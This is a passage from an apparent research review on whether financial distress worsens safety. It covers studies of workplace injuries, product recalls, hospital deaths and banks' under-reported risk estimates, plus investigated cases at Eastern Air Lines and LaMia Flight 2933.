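Airlines also differ in where and what they fly. In Rose's data, Alaskan airlines had about three and a half times as many accidents as comparable airlines elsewhere, and flights abroad were about 35% riskier than domestic ones. If Alaskan airlines also earned less, ignoring geography would make their finances look like the cause of the extra accidents. Comparing each airline with itself over time removes the effect of such permanent differences, but not of changes that come with financial trouble.

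An estimate of how finances affect safety should include some of the changes in a struggling airline's operations. If the airline keeps old aircraft because it can't afford new ones, and they have more accidents, its finances have made it less safe. But if it moves its flights to more dangerous airports because a competitor has taken the others, the extra accidents aren't evidence of how careful it is.

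Regulation probably makes the measured effect smaller. Even a financially weak airline may not legally cut maintenance or training below the FAA's standards. If inspectors also watch weak airlines more closely, the accident rate could stay flat even when managers are under strong pressure to cut spending. Khadivar and colleagues found fewer accidents in countries with a stronger rule of law and better airports, so the limits on what a financially weak airline can do vary by country. Madsen expects the pattern around profit targets to be at least as strong in less regulated industries, such as mining and shipping, but did not test it there.

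## Debt, cash shortages and harm to workers, customers and patients

Most employers face far less supervision than airlines do. In 2012, government inspectors visited fewer than 1.2% of US worksites, as Cohn and Wardlaw note in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016). A factory short of money can therefore put off a repair or shorten training with little risk that an inspector will notice. Workplace injuries are also much more common than air accidents, so researchers can detect smaller effects of financial trouble on safety.

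### Injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw used the injury logs that US employers submit to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They matched the 2002 to 2009 logs of 25,380 workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 public companies that owned them. Employers must record any injury that leads to death, loss of consciousness, time off, lighter duties or treatment beyond first aid. The average workplace had 4.1 injuries a year per 100 workers, and slightly less than a third of injuries led to time off.

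Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), the injury rate at the same workplace was about 5.6% higher the next year. For an average workplace, with 353 employees and about 14.6 injuries a year, that is 0.8 more injuries. Injuries that led to time off rose by 6.5%. Debt predicted injuries up to two years later, but injuries did not predict later debt, so injuries probably weren't causing the borrowing. Companies with less cash also had more injuries, but this link disappeared when the researchers compared each workplace with itself over time.

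A change in debt may still have the same cause as a change in injuries. For example, a company whose management gets worse may borrow more and also hurt more people. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. This was a windfall for companies with profits abroad.
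- When credit markets seized up in 2007 and 2008, companies with a lot of debt about to fall due had to find cash to repay it.
- Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, then fell to the $40s. Oil companies could spend the extra money on their other businesses, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked only at workplaces that did not produce oil.

For each event, they compared the change in injuries at affected workplaces with the change at similar unaffected ones. The third column below gives the change implied by their coefficients. The last column gives their estimate for a much larger change in yearly cash flow, equal to 14.6% of a company's assets (again one standard deviation).

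| Event | Affected workplaces | Change in injury rate | Estimate for the larger cash change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday | 949 | −2.4% | −8.7% |
| Debt due in the credit crisis | 575 | +2.8% | +11.9% |
| Doubling of the oil price | 150 | −2.2% | −8.4% |

The last column is an extrapolation, since the tax holiday and the credit crisis each moved cash by only about 4% of assets. (The 11.9% also looks too high. The published coefficient implies about 9%.)

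Each event is weak evidence on its own. In the credit crisis, the affected and unaffected workplaces were in different industries, and their injury rates were already moving differently. The oil comparison includes only 19 companies, and the tax holiday result is significant only at the 10% level. The results for more serious injuries are less consistent. But the three events affected different companies, and the results were in the same direction each time. After both the tax holiday and the oil price changes, injuries also changed more at companies with more debt. Other causes would have to coincide to produce the same pattern three times, so a shortage of money is the most likely explanation.

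Injuries seem to be expensive for the company too. Cohn and Wardlaw's results imply that when a company's injury rate was one standard deviation higher, its value the following year was lower by 6.1% of book assets, which is closer to 4% of the average company's market value. They report this as a 6.1% lower company value. They estimate that one extra injury costs the company about $99,000, including the higher wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. This figure is rough, because bad management could both lower a company's value and injure its workers.

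If the estimate is about right, a $50,000 machine guard that prevents one injury pays for itself. But the benefit may come years later, and a company that can't borrow may need the $50,000 for this month's wages. A cash shortage can therefore lead a company to skip safety spending that would make its owners richer, even when they aren't using limited liability to shift risk onto others.

Few of the companies in the sample were close to failing. The median company had $4.3 billion in assets and debt equal to about a fifth of that. The study is therefore much better evidence about ordinary cash shortages than about the threat of failure. Cohn and Wardlaw mention that a threat to a company's existence might even reduce injuries, by forcing it to run more efficiently.

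### Debt and broken safety rules

In *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, Golbe and Filer found nearly the opposite for debt. They studied 5,492 inspections of 793 plants between 1972 and 1987 by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety. They measured safety by the number of serious violations that inspectors found.

In the model with industry controls, companies with operating margins five percentage points higher had about 17% fewer serious violations at their plants. But companies with more debt also had fewer violations, especially when their margins were low. The table shows the change in violations implied by the coefficients when long-term debt is 20 percentage points higher as a share of debt and equity.

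| Operating margin | Without industry controls | With industry controls |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative | −22% | −13% |
| Up to 10% | −11% | −10% |
| Over 10% | +1% (not significant) | −6% (not significant) |

Golbe and Filer suggest that a company near bankruptcy may take extra care because an accident could bankrupt it, or that lenders may watch it more closely. The first explanation is what March and Shapira's model predicts for managers who focus on the survival point. However, only about 3% of the inspections were at companies with negative margins, so the top row is based on fewer than 200 inspections.

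The debt result also depends on the statistical model. When Golbe and Filer ignored lasting differences between plants, profitable companies with more debt had more violations. The result reversed when they allowed each plant its own usual level of violations. Their model assumes that this level is unrelated to the owner's debt, although they think plants prone to violations tended to belong to more indebted companies. Correcting for this would probably make debt look even more protective, so it wouldn't remove the conflict with Cohn and Wardlaw. Golbe and Filer also found that inspections were more likely to lead to a fine at companies with more debt, at every level of profitability.

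Both studies could be right because they measured different things. OSHA's safety rules mostly concern equipment and procedures that an inspector can check. A plant in debt could keep a guard on every machine and pass inspection, but injure more people because it laid off its trainers and lengthened its shifts. Golbe and Filer raise a related possibility, that indebted companies prefer safety measures that lenders can easily monitor and take as collateral, which would favor new machines over worker training.

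That can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers have found more violations at indebted companies. *Debt-laden firms are more likely to risk work safety* (2020), a university press release, describes a study of more than 4,000 British manufacturers by Mark Pagell, Di Fan and colleagues. A 20% increase in debt came with a roughly proportionate rise in breaches of health and safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw also cite a study of Chinese coal mining in which companies with more debt had more deaths. On balance, debt seems more likely to make workplaces dangerous than safe, but Golbe and Filer's result casts doubt on whether this holds for companies close to failure.

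### When lenders gain control

Timing might explain some of the disagreement. Managers may be careful while trying to avoid breaching a loan covenant, then cut costs once a breach gives their lenders more power. Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar (2023), in *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety*, studied the period after a breach at 2,049 US companies from 2000 to 2017. All had loans that required them to keep either their net worth or their ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts above a set level.

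A company just below that level is probably much like one just above it, except that its lender has the right to demand repayment. Comparing the two therefore helps separate the effect of the lender's power from that of poor finances. Among companies within 20% of the limit, those in breach had about 25% more safety violations over the next four quarters. In the full sample the figure was 22%, or roughly one extra violation a year for every 14 companies. Chatterjee and colleagues estimate that penalties rose by 83%, but this figure depends heavily on how the analysis treats companies with no penalties, which made up most of the sample.

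The paper calls these violations "accidents", but the data record OSHA enforcement, which can follow a complaint or planned inspection as well as an injury. A separate test using injury records also found an increase. Companies without a credit rating or with high debt had more violations after a breach, while the most unionized quarter of companies showed no significant change.

Lenders can cause this without knowing anything about safety, because they can demand lower costs and let managers decide what to cut. Chatterjee and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies reduced their workforce by about 10% in the year after a breach, which could leave the remaining workers overloaded. If the pump maker's bank demanded similar savings, the company might lose some of the engineers who were supposed to repeat the alarm test.

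### Injuries without a threat to survival

Some companies cut back on safety just to please investors. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied how companies' injury records related to whether their profits fell above or below stock analysts' forecasts. They used more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

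OHS Insider reported in *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* that about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat the forecasts, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The difference is about 12%, and estimates that controlled for other influences ranged from 5% to 15%. The injuries were associated with cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and with higher output per worker.

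Companies that just met their forecasts had more injuries than those that missed them, although they were not the companies in the most trouble. Similarly, the airlines Madsen studied had fewer accidents when their profits were far from the target. A large company's survival does not depend on a penny of earnings per share, but that penny can matter a great deal to its managers. eBay's share price fell 22% when it missed a forecast by one cent, according to *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), by Caskey and Ozel on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

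An increase in injuries at a struggling company may therefore result from pressure to meet a profit target rather than pressure to survive. To separate the two, a researcher would need to compare companies that are equally close to their profit targets but have different chances of failing.

### Product recalls

Customers may be more exposed than workers, who can see some hazards and complain about them. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt or a higher likelihood of distress were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Companies with more debt falling due at the start of the financial crisis also had more recalls, which matches Cohn and Wardlaw's result for injuries. Kini and colleagues also used two sudden, industry-wide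 drops in cash flow.

These findings concern companies in general, so we can only infer what they mean for drugs and medical devices. The same mechanism could apply, since a pump maker that saves money on testing or quality control is more likely to ship a faulty pump. But medical regulators check many products before they go on sale and require manufacturers to report certain failures, which could prevent faults or reveal more of them. The effect on drugs and devices might therefore be smaller or larger than the average across companies.

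Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger. A company has to discover a fault and act on it, and a company short of cash has good reason to put off an expensive recall. Recalls could therefore understate the faults at struggling companies. A cautious company might also recall a product that another would leave on sale.

### Patients in hospitals

Hospitals provide the best evidence of deaths. *Merchants of death* (Aghamolla, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2022) used the Federal Reserve's stress tests of large banks to study US hospitals from 2010 to 2016. These tests check whether a bank could withstand an economic crisis. Tested banks often reduce risky lending afterwards, and hospitals are risky borrowers. A hospital could therefore lose credit because of its bank's size and condition, which are unrelated to the health of the hospital's patients.

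Hospitals that borrowed from tested banks got smaller, shorter and more expensive loans. In response, the average affected hospital treated 367 more patients a year, and its patient revenue rose by 5.7%. Many of the extra patients had milder conditions. The number of doctors did not rise to match, so each doctor had more patients, and the hospitals carried out fewer procedures per patient.

Care became slower and less reliable. One measure was whether heart attack patients had a blocked artery opened within 90 minutes of arriving. On five of six measures of this kind, failures rose by 14% to 22% relative to the average. Aghamolla and colleagues estimate that the affected hospitals together had 1,495 more readmissions and 859 more deaths from pneumonia each year. The change in patients is unlikely to explain this, because admitting people with milder conditions should, if anything, have lowered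 both rates. The effects were stronger at hospitals that had less cash and relied more on bank loans.

The affected hospitals also became more profitable. Aghamolla and colleagues conclude that hospitals normally balance profit against patients' health, and that tighter credit led them to accept worse care in exchange for more profit. Tighter credit therefore changed how much risk the hospitals took, as well as reducing what they spent on safety.

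Ownership seems to affect how hospitals respond to financial stress. In *Can Nonprofits Save Lives Under Financial Stress?*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that when hospitals became less able to borrow, deaths rose more at for-profit hospitals than at nonprofit ones, where the increase was not significant. Patients without private insurance and those with high-risk diagnoses accounted for most of the difference. According to the paper, nonprofits may have done better because they had larger cash reserves and kept paying for staff and equipment even when this reduced their profits.

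Two studies of the 2008 stock market crash, which shrank many hospitals' investments, found less change in treatment. Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody (2017), in *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks?*, found no evidence that nonprofit hospitals cut the cost of treating patients. Some hospitals closed unprofitable services, so some patients may have had to go elsewhere. The other study, by Manuel Adelino and colleagues, found no general shift toward more profitable procedures, though Aghamolla and colleagues report that the worst-hit hospitals did shift. Losing investments may be less damaging than losing credit, because a hospital with a smaller endowment can still borrow to pay its nurses.

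### Less money or a different judgment

The studies of workers and patients are good evidence that a shortage of money can cause harm, probably through lower safety spending. The role of spending is partly an inference, because companies seldom track what they spend on safety, much of which is training time, slower work and better equipment. But the effect of the tax holiday is hard to explain another way. Receiving money from a foreign subsidiary didn't give managers new information about hazards in an American warehouse, so if injuries fell because of that money, the most likely reason is that the company could afford more training, staff or repairs.

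Lost cash may not explain every rise in injuries, however. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) examined 33 changes in US states' corporate tax rates. Injuries rose by 6% after tax increases, or by 9.4% in a comparison of neighboring counties across state borders, but did not fall after tax cuts. The average tax increase was 0.8 percentage points. For a company whose yearly profit is 10% of its assets, that costs 0.08% of assets, and Cohn and Wardlaw's estimates would predict less than 0.1% more injuries. Either the tax study's estimate is too high or managers reacted to something besides the lost cash, such as a lower reported profit.

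Caskey and Ozel suggest on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that managers and workers chasing an earnings target may overlook safety partly because the target is more vivid than a remote chance of injury. The link between earnings targets and injuries was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries raised insurance costs more, and where companies depended on government contracts they could lose over a bad safety record. This could be because such conditions remind managers of the danger, or because managers always knew the danger and these conditions made it more expensive to ignore.

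None of these studies measured how dangerous managers thought their workplaces were, so the results can't show whether financial trouble changed anyone's judgment of risk. As at airlines, the harm could also be too small for managers to notice. A workplace that averages 14.6 injuries a year will have between 8 and 22 in most years by chance alone. If a cut in training added 0.8 injuries a year, managers could study the injury log and honestly conclude that nothing had changed.

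## Whether weak finances change the risk estimates themselves

Managers at factories and airlines seldom record how dangerous they think their operations are, but banks must record their risk estimates because regulators use them to set how much capital each bank needs. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and can absorb losses. A bank that runs short may have to sell new shares at a low price, cut its lending or close. Reporting less risk lowers the amount of capital it needs. Researchers can check these estimates against later losses, or against other banks' estimates for the same borrower.

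### Trading losses beyond the forecast

Large banks measure the risk of the securities they trade by value-at-risk, a loss they expect to exceed on only a small share of days. A bank that reports a one-day value-at-risk of $60 million at the 99% level expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred. Such a day is called an exception. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with accurate estimates should average 0.63 exceptions a quarter however much risk it takes, because doubling its bets should also double its value-at-risk. Too many exceptions therefore suggest a faulty estimate rather than a greater appetite for risk.

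Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted exceptions at 16 large North American and European banks from 2002 to 2013. When a bank started a quarter with equity one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. For a typical bank in the sample, a difference of one standard deviation means equity of about 3.2% of assets instead of 5.2%. The comparison controls for lasting differences between banks and for market shocks that hit them all. Begley and colleagues estimate that a bank with equity this much lower understates its value-at-risk by about 20%.

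Suppose a bank's true one-day value-at-risk is $60 million. The rules in force at the time scaled this up to ten days by multiplying it by the square root of 10, and then multiplied the result by at least 3:

3 × √10 × $60 million ≈ $569 million of capital

If the bank reports $48 million instead, it needs only $455 million and saves $114 million. But if its daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, it will lose more than $48 million on about 3.1% of days, which is about two exceptions a quarter, or eight a year.

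Regulators count exceptions over the past year. The multiplier stays at 3 for a bank with four or fewer, then rises with the count, reaching 4 at ten or more. A multiplier of 3.75 would cancel the bank's saving, but only after the exceptions had accumulated. There is also about one chance in ten that the bank would have four or fewer all year and keep the multiplier of 3. Understating risk therefore works somewhat like a loan, and is worth most to a bank that badly needs capital now and hopes to raise it more cheaply later.

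The amounts were modest for most banks. In 2008 the average requirement for trading risk was $1.67 billion, or 4.1% of a bank's core capital, so understating it by 20% would have freed less than 1% of that capital. The requirement was larger relative to dividends, equaling about half of what the banks paid out that year.

An outdated risk model could produce the same pattern even if a bank had no wish to save capital. The bank might suffer unexpected losses, which would reduce its equity, and then keep having exceptions until it corrected the model. Begley and colleagues tried to rule this out by leaving out 2007, when markets changed suddenly, and separately by controlling for a bank's earlier exceptions, and the result held both times.

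Begley and colleagues also used the penalty rules. A bank about to exceed four exceptions a year has reason to be cautious, while one that has already done so faces extra scrutiny anyway and has less to lose from another exception. Banks with four to eight exceptions in the past three quarters averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. Worse models could explain much of that gap, but they should not produce a sudden jump at the threshold, and Begley and colleagues found no such jump at the other thresholds they tried. However, the group with four to eight exceptions had only 24 observations.

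The result also depends on the financial crisis. When the researchers excluded mid-2007 to the end of 2009 and allowed for differences between banks and quarters, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers failed, equity one standard deviation lower was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. The effect may have been so large because banks were under unusually strong pressure to survive, but an outdated model would also have been most inaccurate then. The study is good evidence that estimates were least reliable at weak banks in a crisis, and somewhat weaker evidence that the banks understated risk to save capital.

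Banks can lower a risk estimate in many ways without breaking a rule. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method and the length of the historical data, and that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. A bank can also change a model's assumptions, as Silicon Valley Bank did before it failed in 2023.

### Different estimates for the same borrower

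For ordinary loans, banks estimate the probability of default, which is the chance that a borrower will fail to repay as agreed, usually within a year. Several banks often share one large loan, so each estimates the same borrower's chance of default. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared these estimates and found that banks with less capital gave lower estimates. The figures here come from their 2014 draft, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, which covers 15 banks and nearly 15,000 US loans from 2010 to 2013.

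The draft compares each estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. The most optimistic bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and the most cautious bank's were 69% above it. When a bank's capital ratio (core capital divided by risk-weighted assets) was one percentage point lower, its estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the median loan's 0.7% default probability. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with a lot reached about one percentage point.

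Such differences affect how much capital a bank needs. With typical terms, a $100 million loan counts as $90 million of risk-weighted assets if the bank estimates a 1.5% probability of default, and $75 million if it estimates 0.8%. If the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of risk-weighted assets, the lower estimate cuts the requirement from $7.2 million to $6 million, about 17%.

The same bank's estimates fell, relative to other banks', when its capital ratio fell. A lasting comfort with risk can't explain that, even if it leads some banks to hold less capital and worry less about their borrowers. Incompetence would cause errors in both directions. The link with capital was at least as strong among lead banks, which arrange a loan and have other reasons to take part in it. This suggests that the link doesn't arise just because banks join only the loans they feel optimistic about. The gap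 in estimates was wider for large loans, risky borrowers and private companies. Low estimates save more capital on large loans, and outsiders know less about private companies, so both patterns fit an effort to save capital.

Plosser and Santos compared banks' risk estimates with one another, not with actual defaults, so the cautious banks may have been wrong. The banks were also in fairly good condition, with an average capital ratio of 13.3%, so the study shows what happens when capital is somewhat scarcer. We can only infer what a bank close to failure would do.

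### Loan officers under pressure

The people who estimate risk at a bank have their own reasons to see a borrower as safe. McNamara and Bromiley (1997), in *Decision making in an organizational setting*, examined errors in the risk ratings that bankers gave to commercial borrowers. The ratings came from actual lending, whereas most earlier research on managers' risk decisions had used experiments or company-wide data. Both cognitive biases and organizational influences affected the ratings, but where both were present, the organizational influences seemed to overwhelm the biases. This suggests that teaching lenders about bias would help less than changing what their bank rewards, although pressure inside a bank can be strong even when the bank is in no danger of failing.

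Closer supervision can also make people reluctant to report higher risk. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that lenders were less likely to persist with failing borrowers when the bank monitored them more closely or gave the decision to someone else, but some lenders then resisted downgrading their borrowers. If a worse rating brings an inspection, a lender has a reason not to give it. Similarly, an engineer at the pump maker may hesitate to report a result that will delay the launch by three months.

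An experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper comes closest to showing that incentives affect the rating itself. They had experienced loan officers evaluate the same loans under different pay schemes. The officers rated the loans as significantly less risky under permissive incentives than when their pay depended on how the loans performed. They also put more effort into screening when their pay depended strongly on loan performance, so the lower risk ratings may have come partly from less careful screening.

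### Warnings at two nuclear plants

Outside banking, the best evidence concerns whether people noticed warnings and followed them up. For *On the Edge*, Marcus and Nichols (1999) interviewed 24 managers at two US nuclear plants. Industry experts considered one plant world class, while the other was among the most troubled in the country. Both had to cut costs to compete with other sources of power, and managers at the stronger plant had to cut its budget by as much as 4%.

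Before the cuts, staff at the stronger plant examined every major component every five years and inspected vulnerable equipment even when its supplier said it was unnecessary. Afterwards, the engineers had more work and were unsure they could stay as watchful. In one incident, some of the people present noticed a problem, but those in charge did not acknowledge it. The staff involved were less experienced and less assertive than their predecessors.

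The weaker plant cut its preventive maintenance program and the number of senior reactor operators. Equipment in one of its reactors was later severely damaged during a shutdown. Earlier studies had identified the kind of operator mistake involved, and managers had promised to deal with the problem but had not followed through. They had already accepted that the danger existed and did not need a better estimate of it, but they lacked the money, time or persistence to remove it.

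Control became more centralized at both plants, as the threat-rigidity hypothesis predicts, but managers at the weaker plant kept buying new programs from consultants instead of relying on familiar responses. The interviews also cannot show that the cuts caused the changes, because both plants were aging, the stronger one was losing experienced staff, and regulators were demanding tighter supervision. Marcus and Nichols had no similar plant with a stable budget for comparison. The managers also described pressure to produce cheaper power, which is closer to ordinary cost-cutting than to pressure to survive.

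Marcus and Nichols also review a study of 74 nuclear plants from 1980 to 1985, in which a low return on assets was followed by more "significant events", such as unexpected reactor behavior or the deterioration of safety equipment. Utilities did respond to warnings once they became serious. In the late 1980s, they raised operations and maintenance spending by 77% at plants on the regulator's watch list, compared with 36% at other plants. This suggests that a shortage of money delayed responses to warnings more than it prevented them, at least in an industry with a powerful regulator.

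### Misreporting, motivated reasoning or a thinner search

A risk estimate can be too low for three reasons. People may know that the risk is higher and misreport it. They may believe the low estimate because wanting it to be true biased how they judged the evidence, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Or they may have collected too little evidence to find the danger. A researcher should expect the other evidence to differ in each case.

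| Source of the low estimate | Risk reflected in private decisions, such as prices | Search for evidence | Effect of rewarding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misreporting | Higher than reported | As thorough as before | Quick |
| Motivated reasoning | About as reported | Tougher on bad news than on good | Partial, because people believe the estimate |
| Thinner search | About as reported | Less thorough throughout | Small, unless the firm can pay for more evidence |

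The interest rates that banks charge are private decisions of this kind. Plosser and Santos found that lead banks with less capital charged more interest for each unit of risk they reported, and that their reported risks explained less of the variation in their interest rates. If these banks had believed their low estimates, or had known little about their borrowers, their interest rates should have matched their reported risks more closely. This suggests misreporting, but the comparison is based on only eight banks. It also doesn't mean that any one person lied, because the staff who set the interest rate may know a borrower well while a separate department chooses a lenient model that it considers sound.

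The experiment with loan officers fits motivated reasoning or a less thorough search better, and the evidence from the nuclear plants mostly fits a less thorough search. A less thorough search may not lower risk estimates in every field. A bank with little data on a borrower could overestimate or underestimate the risk, but testing too few units for a rare fault, as the pump maker did when it tested 200 pumps, usually makes a product look safer than it is.

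A researcher trying to separate the three explanations would need drafts of the estimates, a record of which tests the staff repeated, and the dates when the staff learned about the firm's finances. If engineers investigated the power supply after a pump failed but never after one passed, that would suggest motivated reasoning. The researcher could also run an experiment, giving two groups of engineers the same test results and telling only one group that the company will close if it delays. If that group gave lower risk estimates even when its members were paid more for accurate answers, the threat probably changed what they believed.

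Bank rules may make the effect larger than it would be elsewhere, because they directly reward low estimates. Plosser and Santos cite a German study by Markus Behn and colleagues, which found that banks gave lower default probabilities to loans whose capital requirement depended on the bank's own model than to loans under a fixed rule. Yet the loans under the banks' own models defaulted more often. An airline whose regulator fixes the inspection schedule has less to gain from believing that its engines are safe. The pump maker and an AI lab that interprets its own safety evaluations are closer to the banks, because their estimates help decide whether they can launch. But the pump maker gains only if its estimate falls below the limit, whereas any reduction in a bank's estimate saves some capital.

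Banks also get much quicker feedback. Regulators can compare about 250 daily value-at-risk forecasts a year with actual losses. The pump maker forecasts once, before launch, and may learn that the forecast was wrong only when pumps fail in hospitals.

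## Investigated airline cases

Nobody produces figures for airline maintenance like those that let regulators check a bank's forecasts against its losses every trading day. Investigators can instead read the maintenance logs, question the people who signed them and work out who knew what, and when. They sometimes find dangers that don't appear in accident statistics. In 1990, for example, a grand jury charged Eastern Air Lines with faking maintenance records, and the authorities said that none of the alleged violations had caused an accident or injury.

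However, investigators mostly study cases that ended badly. Suppose that 100 charter airlines are short of money and 100 are not, and that 30 in each group fly with too little spare fuel. If one in 30 of the airlines with too little fuel has a crash, investigators will study two crashes, one of them at an airline that was also short of money. Readers of the report on that crash would naturally connect the two shortages, although in this example the airlines with enough money were just as likely to fly with too little fuel.

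Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out considered the outcome more predictable than others did. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the one memo that mattered from the many the manager had to read.

### Eastern Air Lines

Well before Eastern's bankruptcy, the FAA alleged that the airline had deferred maintenance, failed to make inspections or repairs that the agency had ordered, flown without required equipment, and operated some Boeing 727s with a landing gear part condemned in 1968. Eastern at first resisted the $9.5 million penalty but settled in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Eastern Agrees to Pay Record Fine*. The record penalty equaled only about 2% of the airline's $440 million annual maintenance budget.

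In April 1988 federal officials opened investigations of Eastern and its parent company, Texas Air. The head of the FAA said that Eastern's passengers were not at risk that day but worried that repeated violations would erode the margin of safety, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported.

The machinists' union went on strike in March 1989, and Eastern filed for bankruptcy the same month with $2.5 billion of debt. The airline sold its profitable shuttle service to Donald Trump and other assets to Texas Air and its subsidiary Continental. According to Airways' *Eastern Airlines Files for Chapter 11 Bankruptcy*, the bankruptcy court took Eastern out of Texas Air's control in 1990 and appointed a trustee, Martin Shugrue, to run it.

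The 60-count indictment followed in July 1990 and named the airline and nine managers, including Edward Upton, the former vice president of maintenance and engineering. Andrew Maloney, the US attorney who brought the case, said that top managers had ordered staff to skip maintenance and record it as done. The charges covered July 1985 to October 1989 and concerned airports in New York and Atlanta and the Miami headquarters. According to the Roanoke Times (1990), Maloney said the motive was to get planes into the air, because an airline earns money only when they fly. The Los Angeles Times' *Eastern Fliers Don’t Seem Worried by Indictment* reports that he said the neglected items included radar, landing gear, autopilot instruments and fuel systems.

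Plea talks collapsed because Shugrue was willing to admit fraudulent maintenance and record-keeping but not conspiracy (Roanoke Times, 1990). He called the violations "ancient history". In December, however, a court unsealed an affidavit in which federal investigators alleged that supervisors under pressure to avoid delays had routinely faked repair records from 1987 until November 1990 (Los Angeles Times, 1990). If they were right, the practice had continued under Shugrue, though he may not have known about it.

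Eastern stopped flying in January 1991. It then agreed to plead guilty to seven charges of falsifying records and pay $3.5 million, and prosecutors agreed to drop the other 53 charges. The Los Angeles Times' *Eastern to Admit It Falsified Repair Data* pointed out that the government might never collect the fine, because the airline was being liquidated and the fine was an unsecured claim. Eastern by then closely resembled Shavell's judgment-proof firm. Any money the government did collect would mostly have come at the expense of other creditors.

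The same news item reported that nobody would be prosecuted under the agreement, but the managers' cases continued. *U.S. v. Upton* (Glasser, 1994), the judge's order in the case, records that Upton and 12 other people still faced a 29-count indictment in June 1994. The company's plea confirms that employees falsified records, but it doesn't establish that top managers ordered them to.

The main change at Eastern was in the maintenance and in what staff reported about it. Staff who signed for repairs that nobody had made did so knowingly, rather than because they misjudged the condition of the aircraft. It is much harder to tell what the supervisors thought about the chance of a crash. They may have considered much of the required work unnecessary, and years without a resulting accident would have seemed to prove them right. The false records could also have led pilots and inspectors who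 trusted them to think the aircraft were safer than they were.

The link with survival pressure is weaker. More than four-fifths of the period covered by the indictment came before the bankruptcy filing. Eastern had money trouble then too, but even a healthy airline loses revenue when a plane is on the ground. The alleged practice also lasted through a change of owner, a strike, a bankruptcy and a change of management, so it looks more like an old habit than a response to the threat of closure. Its persistence would fit threat rigidity, in which an organization under threat does more of what it has always done, but also ordinary cost-cutting.

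### LaMia Flight 2933

On November 28, 2016, a jet belonging to LaMia, a small Bolivian charter airline, ran out of fuel and crashed near Medellín, Colombia, while carrying the Brazilian football club Chapecoense to a match. The crash killed 71 people, and six survived. The Colombian aviation authority released its final report in April 2018. Miguel Camacho, who headed its accident investigations, blamed the lack of fuel on "inappropriate risk management" by the airline, according to World Soccer Talk's *Lack of fuel caused 2016 Brazil football team plane crash* (2018).

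LaMia's flight plan listed both the flying time and the fuel endurance as 4 hours 22 minutes. International rules require a jet to carry enough fuel to reach its destination, continue to another airport if necessary and still have about half an hour's fuel left. LaMia had considered refueling at Cobija in northern Bolivia, but the flight left late and the airport closed at night. The crew could still have stopped at Bogotá, but they flew on toward Medellín, where controllers first had to deal with another aircraft's suspected fuel leak.

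A fuel reserve, like an engineer's safety factor, covers what nobody can predict exactly, such as headwinds, queues and other delays. By leaving without one, the crew cut their safety margin to about zero. The flight plan showed the shortage, so the evidence is much stronger that they changed their threshold for flying than that they misjudged the fuel. The pilot may still have underestimated the chance of a delay. If he had landed safely after earlier flights with little fuel to spare, he may have come to see such flights as less risky, as participants in Sitkin and Weingart's racing experiment did after their gambles succeeded.

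DW's *Bolivian airline responsible for Chapecoense crash* reports that the pilot, Miguel Quiroga, co-owned LaMia. In a larger airline, a dispatcher or chief pilot with no stake in the company might have insisted on a fuel stop. At LaMia, the pilot himself stood to gain from keeping the flight's costs down. Limited liability does not explain his decision not to stop, because it can only protect an owner's property from the airline's creditors, and Quiroga was on the plane and died in the crash.

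A struggling airline has a reason to avoid a fuel stop, which adds landing fees and flying time, but this does not show that LaMia skipped the stop to survive. Camacho's explanation concerns how the airline managed risk and does not mention its finances. The late departure and the wish to reach Medellín that night could explain the decision even if LaMia had enough cash. DW also reported that a lawyer for the co-pilot said Quiroga had not completed the required training hours, which suggests another explanation. Evidence of survival pressure would have to show that the airline needed the savings, for example through unpaid bills or messages in which Quiroga weighed the cost of the stop. Even then, it would help to know whether LaMia had made such stops when it had more money.

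### ValuJet: growth instead of distress

ValuJet's managers faced a different pressure because the low-fare airline had been flying for less than three years and was adding planes and routes quickly. On May 11, 1996, a fire broke out in the cargo hold of ValuJet Flight 592 soon after takeoff from Miami. The plane crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board, as the Los Angeles Times' *An Air Disaster's Legacy* recounts.

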